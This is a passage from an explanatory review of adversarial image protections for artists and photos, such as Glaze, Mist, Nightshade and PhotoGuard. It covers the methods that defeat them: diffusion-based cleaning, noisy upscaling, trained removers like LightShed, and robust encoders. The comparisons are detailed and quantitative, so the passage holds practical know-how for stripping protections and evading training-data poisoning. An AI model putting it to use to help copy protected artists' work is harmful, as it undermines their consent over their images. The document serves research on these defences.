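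The Glaze team's doubts about IMPRESS may well be justified. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, cleaning with IMPRESS made edited pictures less like the normal result than no cleaning did for five of the six protections tested. The method's repeated encoding and decoding probably damages the picture more than it helps. However, a copier who learns of this weakness can choose another cleaning method.

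Version 2.0 of both Glaze and Mist came out after Hönig and colleagues had finished their user study. The researchers then tried their methods on the new versions, and neither protected against them. Glaze 2.1 addressed these methods directly. Hönig and colleagues accept that it protects against the specific methods they used, but expect that copiers could adapt to it too. The 2026 studies discussed below tested other tools, so they provide no independent check on version 2.1.

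### General editors against protections and watermarks

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked whether a copier still needs a purpose-built cleaning method. They ran eight case studies on six schemes, using several versions of Stable Diffusion, FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the schemes are watermarks or tracing marks, which identify a picture without disrupting a model. Three of the case studies concern Mist.

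UnGANable, one of the disruptive schemes, protects faces from being manipulated with a generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator. To alter a face, the copier must first find a latent from which the generator reproduces it. UnGANable's perturbation makes the generator produce a different person instead. The researchers kept only photographs on which this worked, so without cleaning the identity matched in 0% of cases. After cleaning with Stable Diffusion 3, it matched in 78%, and with Stable Diffusion 1.5, in 63%. Ordinary blurring also reached 63%, which suggests that UnGANable was fragile to begin with.

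For Mist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings. They then used CLIP to rank possible styles for each generated picture. The comparison included INSIGHT, an older method. INSIGHT uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide because a camera captures roughly what a person sees.

| Training pictures | Van Gogh ranked first | Van Gogh among the top three |
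|---|---|---|
| Protected with Mist | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Cleaned with INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| Cleaned with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% |

Cleaning clearly restored some of the style, but CLIP still ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the pictures. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that the cleaning made Mist ineffective. That is hard to judge because the comparison has no row for a model trained on the unprotected paintings. If CLIP rarely ranks Van Gogh first even for such a model, 4.1% could be almost complete recovery, but if it usually does, much of the protection survived.

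They also asked fifteen people to judge pictures of cats generated after textual inversion on protected or cleaned photographs. The participants compared these with pictures from a model that had learned from unprotected photographs. When GPT-4o had cleaned the photographs, participants found the resulting cats more fitting than those from unprotected photographs in more than 80% of pairs. GPT-4o evidently improved the photographs as well as cleaning them. This helps a copier who wants a convincing cat, but such improvements may not preserve an artist's style.

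The study also found no statistically significant difference between versions made from unprotected photographs and those made from photographs that still had Mist's perturbation. It used only about 20 pairs of each kind, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But if the judges could not detect Mist's protection before cleaning, their answers cannot show that FLUX removed it.

### When the cleaning model differs from the surrogate

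*Purify Once, Edit Freely* tested EditorClean, a cleaner built by training a small add-on for a FLUX model on about 2,000 public pictures with random noise and no protected ones. All the protections used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as their surrogate. Its denoiser is a U-Net, while FLUX uses a transformer.

The test covered 2,100 edits in which a model replaced part of a picture according to a prompt. It compared each edited picture with the same edit of the clean original. The table gives the PSNR between the two, in decibels, when the copier used Stable Diffusion 1.5. A higher value means the two pictures are more alike. AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard are tools designed to protect against this kind of edit.

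| Cleaning | PhotoGuard | Mist | AdvPaint | DiffusionGuard | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 15.2 | – |
| JPEG | 16.4 | 16.3 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 22.2 |
| IMPRESS | 14.3 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 20.8 |
| GrIDPure | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| EditorClean | 17.5 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 19.6 |

The last column shows how much each method changes the outcome when there is no perturbation to remove. GrIDPure scores between 16.1 and 16.6 whether or not the picture was protected, so it removes nearly all of the protection, and almost all of the remaining loss comes from the damage GrIDPure itself does to the picture. EditorClean does less damage and removes almost all of the effect of AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, but about two decibels of PhotoGuard's and Mist's effect remain.

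These perturbations had a budget of 16/255, more than in most of the tests described so far. At 8/255, JPEG compression gave better results than EditorClean on images protected with DiffusionGuard (20.3 decibels versus 19.4), because it changes the picture less. Simple methods may therefore work best for a copier when the perturbation is faint.

The researchers also tried to imitate three artists with textual inversion, at a budget of 8/255. CLIP recognised the right style in 99.7% of pictures without protection and in 0.7% with Mist. JPEG compression raised the figure for Mist to 90.3%, and EditorClean raised it to 99.3%. These results can't be compared directly with the 4.1% that Pleimling and colleagues measured after cleaning Mist with FLUX, because the two studies used different artists and fine-tuning methods, and CLIP's accuracy depends on which styles it can choose from. The 4.1%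 is also harder to interpret because it has no unprotected baseline.

To check whether EditorClean works only because FLUX is a stronger model than Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers computed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist perturbations directly on Step1X-Edit, a recent editor that, like FLUX, uses a transformer. Cleaning with the FLUX-based tool still brought edits in Step1X-Edit much closer to normal, from 17.7 to 23.0 decibels for Mist. The differences between the two transformers were evidently enough for the cleaning to work.

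A new editor can make a separate cleaning step unnecessary. The researchers gave protected pictures to ChatGPT, Gemini and three other current editors, and all five made the edits with apparently normal quality. The researchers show only a few examples and no measurements, so the results are best treated as an illustration.

Cleaning a small collection need not take long. On an older high-end graphics card, EditorClean took about one minute per picture, GrIDPure about three and IMPRESS about twelve. A copier could clean 20 pictures with EditorClean in about 20 minutes.

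### Repairing the latent instead of the picture

Xu and colleagues developed a method, TS-LFO, that changes the latent and leaves the pixels for later. If X_p is the protected picture and D is the decoder, the program starts from the latent z of X_p and adjusts it to lower

‖D(z) − X_p‖² + λ_τ · ‖ε_θ(z_τ, τ) − ε‖²

The first term keeps the decoded picture close to the one the copier downloaded. The second is the denoiser's training loss, which AdvDM raises. TS-LFO lowers this loss until the denoiser can easily learn from the latent again. The weight λ_τ grows with the time step because the loss is smaller when there is more noise, and a fixed weight would let one term dominate.

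This tends to blur the picture, so the program decodes the latent, pulls back every colour value that has moved too far from X_p, and encodes the result again. The copier doesn't have the original, but the protected picture is a good substitute because the two differ by no more than the budget.

The test used photographs of 50 people, a budget of 16/255 and DreamBooth fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows ISM, which measures how closely generated faces resemble the real person. ISM was 0.465 without protection or cleaning.

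| Cleaning | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | AdvDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.256 | 0.246 |
| Added noise | 0.437 | 0.436 | 0.344 |
| IMPRESS | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.283 |
| DiffPure | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.362 |
| GrIDPure | 0.410 | 0.446 | 0.340 |
| TS-LFO | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.369 |

TS-LFO had the best result for all three tools, but random noise alone achieved most of the recovery. This is a problem for the publisher because anyone can add noise. IMPRESS barely helped against PhotoGuard, although it was made for perturbations of that type.

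AdvDM withstood cleaning better than the other two. Even after cleaning with TS-LFO, the generated faces had a much weaker likeness than those made from unprotected images. Recovery was also incomplete with textual inversion, for which Xu and colleagues used FID, a measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones. AdvDM raised FID on faces from 188 to 257, and TS-LFO lowered it to 225, reversing slightly less than half of the increase.

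TS-LFO also raised the score for unprotected photographs from 0.465 to 0.480. Part of its success therefore comes from making any picture easier to learn, so comparing its results with uncleaned originals overstates how much protection it removed. The method requires full access to a latent diffusion model's encoder and denoiser, which a copier has with Stable Diffusion but not with a commercial service.

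### Light processing and heavy cleaning

Park and colleagues compared mild changes that a website or an image program might make anyway with redrawing by a large model. They used the same ten people for every method and a budget of 12/255. The table shows FSS, their combined score for recognisable faces. Lower values mean better protection.

| Cleaning | No protection | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | PDM |
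|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| WebP | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.323 | 0.165 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.176 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| FLUX | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

A single JPEG compression removed almost all of PhotoGuard's protection, though PhotoGuard had been among the best older methods on untouched pictures. MetaCloak gave less protection to begin with but lost little of it to JPEG, blur or resizing. Its developers had computed it through random transformations so that it would survive such changes.

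PDM kept a large share of its effect under every mild change, including WebP and blur, although its training had included only JPEG, resizing and noise. A version trained without those three operations protected less well after JPEG (0.209 against 0.123 for the full version) and slightly less well when nobody cleaned the images (0.100 against 0.070). Park and colleagues suspect that the random changes during training also help the perturbation work on a model whose parameters shift during fine-tuning.

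PDM held up less well on artworks than on faces. Before cleaning, it reduced the CSD style score from 0.414 to 0.145. After JPEG compression, the score was 0.280, compared with 0.398 for unprotected art compressed the same way. An artist therefore keeps some protection if a website compresses the upload, but less than the results on faces suggest.

Noisy upscaling removed all the protection. Protected faces scored between 0.404 and 0.413 for every method tested, compared with 0.408 for unprotected faces. On artworks, PDM scored 0.400 and unprotected pictures 0.402. FLUX had nearly the same effect, and the small remaining differences are no larger than the variation in the unprotected column. The cleaning also did almost no harm to the copier's results, since noisy upscaling left the likeness in unprotected photographs as good as before.

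### Protections that anticipate the cleaning

A tool that can prepare for JPEG compression might also be able to prepare for cleaning by a diffusion model. Pleimling and colleagues tested this with UnGANable on 17 photographs that their cleaning method had restored. After each round of computing the perturbation, they cleaned the photograph with SDXL so that the next round would compensate for what was lost. When they then cleaned the finished photographs as a copier would, the perturbation survived in only three of the 17.

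UnGANable's objective normally improves steadily from round to round, but with the cleaner included in the computation, it stopped improving after four rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with SIREN, a tracing mark that is supposed to reappear in whatever a fine-tuned model generates. Cleaning also defeated the adapted version of SIREN completely, and detection fell from 99% to zero.

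These two attempts used the same basic approach, so they don't show that such a perturbation is impossible. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, had far more success with classifiers. They placed a cleaning model in front of a classifier and computed perturbations through both, averaging over several random runs of the cleaner. The perturbations also worked against cleaning methods that weren't used to compute them, including filters, compression and diffusion models. After cleaning with these methods, the classifier still gave a wrong label in 80.4% of cases on average, at a budget of only 4/255.

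Cleaning therefore does not defeat every perturbation, and if a copier relies on one well-known method, a publisher could in theory prepare a picture to withstand it. But the result does not carry over directly to generators. An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a publisher has to disturb the picture enough to spoil fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also used the same classifier throughout, while a publisher cannot predict which cleaning method the copier will use or which model they will then fine-tune.

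Another idea is to put the perturbation into gradual colour changes across large areas, because cleaning models mostly redraw fine detail. Pleimling and colleagues found some support for this in VINE, a watermark that works this way, whose detection rate fell only to 87.8% after cleaning with FLUX. However, much of the mark was near the edges of the picture, and trimming a thin border reduced detection to 6.6%. A watermark also only needs to remain detectable, which is easier than protecting an image.

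Park and colleagues propose including heavy cleaning methods and several different surrogates in PDM's training. This would be too slow if a tool had to do it for each picture, but a generator's developers would need to do it only once. It is not yet known whether this would work.

### What would count as a fair test

In an adaptive test, the copier knows about the protection and chooses a method to get around it. Hönig and colleagues cite the history of adversarial examples to argue for such tests. Researchers proposed many defences for classifiers, and most looked convincing until someone designed an attack against that particular defence. This kept happening even after adaptive tests became customary, because developers often tested their own defences against attacks that were too weak.

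Similarly, Mist's developers reported that it withstood DiffPure, but they had used an old diffusion model that worked at low resolution. DiffPure worked much better when Hönig and colleagues ran it with a newer model. Tests should therefore use the strongest cleaning models available and be repeated when better ones appear, because copiers will be able to use those on pictures already online.

Which model the copier uses matters as much. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* recommends that every evaluation include models of a different family and architecture from the surrogate, as well as the ordinary processing that pictures undergo after publication. Most tools in this section would have seemed to work reasonably well if they had been tested only on the surrogate.

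Some of the disagreements above come from missing baselines. A test needs results for unprotected pictures, both uncleaned and after the same cleaning, to separate leftover protection from damage done by the cleaner. It also has to show that the protection worked before cleaning. If the copier may choose the best of several attempts on protected pictures, the test should allow the same number on unprotected ones.

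At least in tests of style mimicry, the judges should be people, preferably artists. Of the studies here, only the one by Hönig and colleagues used both human judges and work by contemporary artists, and its judges were crowd workers. Studies should also report results for each artist, because a median of 40% is little use to an artist who needs to know how well a tool protects their own work.

Hönig and colleagues mostly combined tools that already existed when Glaze and Mist came out, and did not search for the best possible cleaning method. If a protection fails against such methods, it is unlikely to stop a determined copier. Passing even a good test, however, does not show that a protection would withstand methods nobody has thought of yet.

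Glaze is harder to test than the others because its code is not public, so Hönig and colleagues had to run their pictures through the released Windows program. Keeping the code private slows down researchers who want to use Glaze's objective in their own computations, but it does little to prevent noisy upscaling, which requires no knowledge of the tool.

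## Detectors and models trained to withstand perturbations

A copier who knows which tool protected a picture can do more than noisy upscaling, because Glaze, Nightshade and Mist are free to download. Anyone can run their own pictures through these tools to collect thousands of pairs of clean and protected versions. A neural network can learn from these pairs to recognise a perturbation, remove it or ignore it.

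### How LightShed extracts a perturbation

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) builds a system of this kind around an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a small array of numbers and normally reconstructs the input from them. This one instead receives a protected picture and returns only the perturbation. For each training pair of clean and protected pictures, subtracting the clean picture from the protected one gives the correct output.

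As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes it, the trained system handles a new picture as follows:

1. The autoencoder suppresses the picture's content and produces a map δ̂, its estimate of the perturbation.
2. The program calculates the entropy of δ̂, which measures how varied the map is.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture as protected.
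4. It subtracts δ̂ from the flagged picture.

In its simplest form, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of the map's entries that have the value i. If all entries are the same, H is 0. If the entries are split equally among four values, H is 2. For a clean picture, the autoencoder should return a nearly blank map, so a high entropy indicates a perturbation. Researchers also call these perturbations "low-entropy", meaning that their entropy is low compared with that of the pictures themselves.

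Subtracting a correct estimate of the perturbation leaves the brushwork as it was, unlike redrawing the image with a diffusion model. But subtracting a poor estimate can add to the perturbation. Suppose the publisher's tool raised a colour value from 128 to 140. If the autoencoder estimates the change as +11, subtraction gives 129, which is almost right. If it estimates −12, subtraction gives 152, which doubles the error.

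### Detection rates

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 99.98% of the pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean pictures in the test. The University of Cambridge's announcement calls the 99.98% figure "accuracy", but it covers only the protected pictures.

The loss filter in the Nightshade team's tests missed more than half of the poison, whereas LightShed would miss one poisoned image in 5,000. By the Nightshade team's 2% relation, corrupting a large concept takes about 19,720 poison images. If publishers posted that many, about four would get past LightShed, so they would have to post nearly 99 million to get 19,720 through.

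A model builder can also tolerate some false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of a collection of 600 million pictures, the builder would lose 6 million clean ones and still have 594 million. Filtering would still work if the 100% figure were much lower.

These calculations assume that the test pictures resemble those on the web, which sites compress and resize when they are uploaded. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, LightShed still reconstructs perturbations well after moderate processing and when a publisher has applied two tools to the same picture.

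It's less clear how well LightShed works on tools it was not trained on. Foerster and colleagues say that it generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise them. The version Pleimling and colleagues received had been trained on Nightshade, Glaze, Mist and MetaCloak. Recognising a fifth tool that was not in the training data is harder than recognising those four with one model, and the 99.98% figure does not measure how well LightShed does this.

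Someone building a remover can add images from each new protection tool to the training data once the tool is public. *GLEAN* (2024) described a remover trained on images from Glaze 2.1, the version made to withstand noisy upscaling, and reported promising results. Keeping Glaze's code private does not prevent this, because anyone who can run the program can make the training pairs of original and protected images.

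At the speeds Park and colleagues measured on one graphics card, making 10,000 pairs to train a remover would take about three hours with PDM and 68 days with MetaCloak, not counting MetaCloak's preparation. A faster tool is more convenient for publishers, but removers are also easier to train against it.

Copiers cannot simply download LightShed, because its researchers share the code only on request and only for research, according to the project page. The researchers describe the work as a call for better protections.

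### A disputed result on Mist

Subtracting a perturbation may not repair the picture, even when a model has recognised the perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues tested LightShed's repairs in their user study on pictures of cats. They cleaned Mist-protected photographs with the autoencoder supplied by LightShed's developers, then generated new cat pictures from the cleaned photographs in the same way as for the other cleaning methods.

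The participants preferred the cats generated from unprotected photographs in over 85% of pairs, both for quality and for how well the picture matched the word "cat". Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed does not effectively remove Mist. One of them, Murtuza Jadliwala, also co-wrote the LightShed paper.

When participants compared unprotected photographs with versions that still carried Mist's perturbation, they saw less noise in the unprotected version every time but showed no clear preference on the other five questions. They found the unprotected version more realistic in only 44% of these pairs, compared with about 90% when the other version had been cleaned with LightShed. If LightShed had merely failed to remove Mist, the two figures should be similar, so it seems more likely that subtraction damaged the photographs.

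The test conditions may have contributed to this. Pleimling and colleagues used 256-by-256-pixel images and reduced LightShed's output from its usual 512 by 512 to match. They also used the latest version of Mist, which may produce different patterns from those the autoencoder was trained on. Noisy upscaling, the strongest method in Hönig and colleagues' study, also did badly in these tests, where the unprotected version looked more realistic in 85% of pairs. Pleimling and colleagues' study was too small to separate these possible causes.

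The result is still relevant to people who copy images in practice, because publishers use many image sizes and tool versions. A trained remover may need retraining whenever the size or version changes, while a general image editor does not. In the same study, participants preferred GPT-4o's results to LightShed's in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the question.

Pleimling and colleagues also trained a remover for UnGANable, the tool that protects faces from manipulation, by fine-tuning an SDXL-based editor on 5,000 pairs of clean and protected faces. After removal, a generator could reproduce the right person from 69.7% of the faces, compared with 63.7% when ordinary SDXL was used. But the newer Stable Diffusion 3 reached 77.8% without any such training. The trained editor also changed the photographs more, with a PSNR of 25.3 decibels instead of 30.7.

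### Why the perturbations are recognisable

The autoencoder can learn to find a perturbation in a new picture only if perturbations have something in common. If a tool changed each colour value at random, training on thousands of perturbations would not help the autoencoder predict the next one.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, from December 2025, looked for this common structure. The researchers took nine pictures in different styles and prepared four versions of each: clean, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They ran all 36 images through LightShed and recorded the network's internal activations.

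The four versions of each picture stayed close together in LightShed's internal representation, so the network still grouped pictures mainly by content and did not place perturbed ones in a separate region. Within each group, smaller differences depended on which tool had made the perturbation.

The researchers also analysed the perturbations as combinations of waves. Any picture can be described this way, with short waves forming the fine detail and long waves the large shapes. In a picture of a picket fence, for example, the strongest waves run across the vertical boards. Random noise has about the same strength at every wavelength and in every direction, but Glaze's and Nightshade's perturbations were strongest along the directions that were already strong in the picture.

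This would explain how a perturbation can be hard to see but easy to detect. Viewers hardly notice detail that follows the lines of a picture, but a network can learn the rule it follows. The rule probably arises because the tools use the gradient of a particular encoder, which responds to the edges and textures in the picture.

Applying two tools in succession made the pictures easier to detect. An artist who uses both Glaze and Nightshade for extra protection may therefore increase the chance of detection.

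The researchers tested what makes a perturbation detectable by adding artificial patterns to a clean picture and varying their randomness, position and strength. Detectability depended on the combination of these properties and on the wavelengths involved. They hope that more random and less evenly spread perturbations will be harder to detect.

This may be difficult to do without weakening the protection, because any part of the budget that a tool uses for randomness is unavailable for disrupting the copier's model. The tool might instead choose at random among several equally effective perturbations, but a builder could generate examples of those too.

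Some of the evidence is thin. Nine pictures is a very small sample, and because the researchers measured with LightShed, some of the results reflect properties of LightShed as much as those of the perturbations. A detector built differently might rely on other clues.

*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) studied perturbations meant to stop a classifier from learning anything useful from a picture. It used an autoencoder that could store very little about each picture, so its reconstruction left out most of the perturbation. A second network could then train on what was left out and learn to predict the perturbation without ever seeing a clean picture. The perturbation was much easier to predict when a method added the same pattern to every picture of a class. A tool that reuses one pattern is therefore especially vulnerable, and someone training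 a network against it may not even need to run the tool to collect pairs of clean and perturbed pictures.

### The precedent in facial recognition

A similar contest took place in facial recognition before the first tools for artists appeared. A recogniser computes a list of numbers for a new face and compares it with the lists for photographs of known people. Fawkes and LowKey perturb the photographs that people post so that the recogniser computes the wrong lists for them and fails to match them with a later, unaltered photograph of the same person.

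*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways to overcome perturbations meant to prevent facial recognition. The first was to run public perturbation tools on photographs of other people and train a recogniser on the results, labelled with the correct names. The recogniser learned to identify people despite the perturbations. The second was to wait for newer recognisers. Those that came out after the tools could identify people in protected photographs without any special training. The paper also showed that someone with access to a tool could detect its perturbations in new photographs.

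Their main argument was that a publisher perturbs a photograph once, but the perturbation then has to work against every model that anyone trains later. This applies equally to artists' pictures.

This comparison is limited because image generators, unlike recognisers, have to reproduce fine detail. A recogniser only has to identify the person in a photograph, so it can ignore that detail without becoming less accurate. Training a generator to ignore small changes could remove some of the texture that makes its pictures convincing.

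### An encoder that ignores perturbations

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, tested whether this cost is avoidable. They applied adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbations computed against it, to Stable Diffusion's encoder. Each training step has two parts:

1. Ten rounds of projected gradient descent look for the perturbation δ, within a budget of 8/255, that does most damage to the picture after encoding and decoding.
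2. The program adjusts the encoder so that the decoded picture looks like the clean original despite δ.

In the second part, the program lowers

α · ‖E(X) − E₀(X)‖² + R(D(E(X + δ)), X)

where E is the encoder in training, E₀ is the original encoder and D is the decoder, which stays unchanged. R measures the difference between two pictures, using squared differences and LPIPS. (Strictly, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the latent, and the first term compares both.)

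The first term keeps the latents of clean pictures close to their old values, so Stable Diffusion's denoiser still receives the kind of input it was trained on. A builder can therefore replace the encoder and keep the rest of the model. The second term makes the encoder robust.

Lee and colleagues tested the new encoder on 5,000 clean photographs. They encoded and decoded each one, then compared the result with the original. They also trained a version without the first term:

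| Encoder | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.68 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| Robust | 24.46 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| Robust, without the first term | 26.55 | 0.23 | 15.46 |

The robust encoder was slightly better than the original on two measures and slightly worse on LPIPS. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can improve both quality and robustness. But the original encoder received no extra training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself rather than the perturbations.

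In the last row, without the first term, PSNR rose but LPIPS and FID became much worse. Blurring could produce this combination, since a blurred picture can be close to the original in its colour values and still look wrong. Reducing the weight α increased robustness. On pictures protected with PhotoGuard, the PSNR after encoding and decoding was 19.7 decibels with the original encoder, 21.8 with α = 0.1, 27.2 with α = 0.01 and 28.4 with α = 0.001. Lee and colleagues chose 0.01, giving up some robustness to preserve quality on clean pictures.

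To check that a generator can learn from the new latents, they trained one with each encoder. FID was 91.5 with the original encoder and 91.3 with the robust one. Both values are poor, presumably because the training was short, so the test doesn't show whether a fully trained generator would lose fine detail.

They then edited 100 protected photographs and compared the results with edits of the unprotected originals. Lower FID and higher CLIP similarity mean that the protection changed the edits less:

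| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, robust encoder | CLIP, original encoder | CLIP, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.723 | 0.883 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.791 | 0.893 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.841 | 0.907 |

The robust encoder greatly weakened PhotoGuard and Mist. Glaze changed the edits less to begin with, so there was less to recover. It is hard to tell how much protection was left, because FID is rarely close to zero for sets of only 100 pictures, even when the sets are very similar. The three values with the robust encoder are close together, which suggests that much of the remaining FID may be due to the small sample.

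To test Nightshade, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and varied the amount of poison. Small amounts corrupted a concept when the model used the original encoder, but the attack rarely succeeded with the robust one, even when they raised the perturbation budget to 15/255, almost twice the value used in training. For example, a model trained on poisoned images of cakes still drew cakes rather than cars.

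This defence is attractive to a builder because it doesn't require finding the poison. Training used 100,000 pictures, each seen once. The ten rounds of projected gradient descent make each step take roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, but the builder only has to do this training once. Afterwards, the robust encoder runs as fast as the original, whereas a builder who relies on DiffPure has to clean every new picture.

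The results presumably describe publishers who don't know about the new encoder, since tools such as PhotoGuard normally compute their perturbations on the original one. A publisher could compute them on the new encoder instead. Lee and colleagues show that its latents change more smoothly when they alter a picture in two random directions, but a tool wouldn't choose its directions at random. After adversarial training, a perturbation usually has to be larger to have the same effect, and a publisher may not be able to enlarge it that much and keep it invisible.

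The three protections against editing also act wholly or partly through the encoder. AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth target the denoiser, and AdvDM was the hardest to remove in the tests of TS-LFO. A robust encoder might weaken these two as well, because every perturbation passes through it, but the results for PhotoGuard don't show by how much.

### Fine-tuning that keeps noise and content apart

A copier can also leave the encoder unchanged and change how the model learns from protected pictures. This requires knowing what goes wrong during ordinary fine-tuning.

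*Investigating and Defending Shortcut Learning in Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes that perturbations cause the model to learn a shortcut. In CLIP's representation, a perturbed photograph no longer matches its caption well. A model fine-tuned on perturbed photographs captioned "a photo of sks person" therefore associates "sks" with the noise pattern as well as the face, and later prompts containing "sks" produce both. The paper's defence aims to separate the two during fine-tuning, so that "sks" refers only to the person. The paper also warns that heavy purification removes information from the picture along with the perturbation.

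Zheng and colleagues instead attributed the damage to a correction that the model learns and then applies where there is nothing to correct. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different defences. Better captions or extra words could help if the model associates the noise with a word, but a correction that affects everything it generates would be harder to separate from the subject.

Styborski (2025) found in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion* that, during textual inversion, the model learned the poison mainly at low and middle time steps, up to about step 600 of the 1,000 that Stable Diffusion uses. At higher steps, the random noise added in training probably hides the perturbation. The study also introduced semantic sensitivity maps, which show how strongly the training loss responds to each word of the caption.

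Someone copying the pictures could therefore train a model only on the noisier steps, which would also save the time needed to clean the pictures. The copies would probably lose detail, because a model learns fine texture at the less noisy steps. This might be acceptable for copying the overall shape of an object, but it would be a bigger problem for copying an artist's brushwork.

### When the builder drops protected pictures

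A model builder with a reliable detector can delete every flagged picture before training instead of cleaning it, so the poison never reaches the model. A company with hundreds of millions of pictures can easily spare the flagged ones, and deleting them is less risky than cleaning them, since a poor repair could leave poison in the training set.

If a company detects and deletes a picture treated with Nightshade, the picture can't damage the model, but it does stay out of the training set, which may be all the publisher wanted. The Nightshade team proposed the tool as a disincentive to training without permission, because companies can ignore opt-out lists and instructions to web crawlers. A perturbation that leads a company to delete the picture works like an opt-out request that the company has its own reasons to respect.

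This exclusion is incomplete because it applies only to the protected file. The artist's older work and unperturbed copies of the same picture may still be in the collection, and a model could also learn the style from other people's imitations.

Deletion is also less likely when a copier wants to copy one particular artist. If all 20 available pictures are protected, deleting them leaves nothing to train on, so the copier has to clean them or give up. If only some are protected, the copier can use a detector to pick out the unprotected ones, even if the pictures have no dates, and train on those without removing any perturbations.

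Even a large company can choose to repair a perturbed picture instead of deleting it. LightShed estimates the perturbation in order to detect it, so repairing the picture only requires subtracting that estimate. As long as repairs are unreliable, deletion is safer for the company and better for the publisher. If repairs become reliable, a company that wants the pictures will have no technical reason to leave them out of its training data.

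## What theory says about the limits

Tests can only cover existing models and cleaning methods, but a picture posted today may still be online in ten years. A proof could in principle cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved several results about perturbations, some of which favour publishers and others copiers. Most of these results concern classifiers, and they are weaker than their names suggest.

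### The publisher moves first

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, describe the contest over perturbed training data as a game with a fixed order of moves. Adapted to image generators, it goes like this:

1. The publisher chooses a perturbation δ within the budget η and posts X + δ.
2. The copier downloads X + δ and chooses a procedure Γ, which can combine any cleaning method, base model and training script.
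3. The copier runs Γ. Let S(Γ(X + δ)) be the quality of the resulting imitations.

If G is the set of all procedures available to the copier, the best result the publisher can guarantee is

min_δ max_{Γ ∈ G} S(Γ(X + δ))

Nobody can calculate this, because nobody can list every procedure in G. A protection tool instead makes S(Γ₀(X + δ)) as small as it can for one assumed procedure Γ₀, such as fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. Since Γ₀ is only one of the copier's options, the copier's best result is at least as good as the result with Γ₀, and may be much better.

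Some tools account for several procedures, but they usually optimise an average. MetaCloak averages over random transformations, and *SPIN* maximises the average disruption over slightly varied stages of an edit. Suppose a perturbation holds the success rate to 5% for nine procedures but lets the tenth succeed 50% of the time. The average is only 9.5%, but a copier who tries all ten will find the tenth and use it.

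G also grows over time, since new models appear and the old ones remain available. For a picture already online, the copier's best possible result can therefore improve but never get worse. Hönig and colleagues conclude that artists are "necessarily at a disadvantage".

This argument proves that moving second can't hurt the copier, but not that it helps much. If some perturbation worked against every procedure in G, the copier would gain nothing from choosing last. The order of play is therefore a good reason to distrust any guarantee based on tests, but it doesn't show that protection is useless. That would require a proof that each perturbation within the budget has a procedure that defeats it.

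There is an informal reason to expect this, at least for perturbations people can't see. A painter can study a protected picture and imitate its style by hand, so the picture still contains everything an imitator needs. A model that processed pictures enough like a person does could use it too. But this doesn't establish when such a model will exist or whether a particular copier will have it.

Copiers who always run the same popular script also in effect give up the advantage of moving second, because the publisher can download that script and compute a perturbation against it. The same applies to cleaning, since the perturbations of Wang and colleagues also withstood cleaners that weren't used to compute them. But perturbations computed against a simple cleaner worked only weakly against a stronger diffusion model, so the publisher would have to compute them against a good cleaner.

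### The reply from cost

Developers of protection tools often don't claim to guarantee protection. The PhotoGuard paper is called *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, and Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, hope that unauthorised users of data will be "disincentivized". A copier gives up if getting around the protection takes more effort than the imitation is worth, even when a working method exists.

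This reply holds regardless of who moves first, but it is weaker when cleaning takes little time. Cleaning one artist's pictures is quick, while cleaning a company's whole collection can be very slow, so the reply is much stronger against mass collection than against someone targeting a particular artist. Even against mass collection, the delay may not last, because one person can write a cleaning program and share it with everyone else.

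Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust a protection tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. These artists could end up worse off than if they had no tool, even if it deters half of all copiers.

### Unlearnable examples

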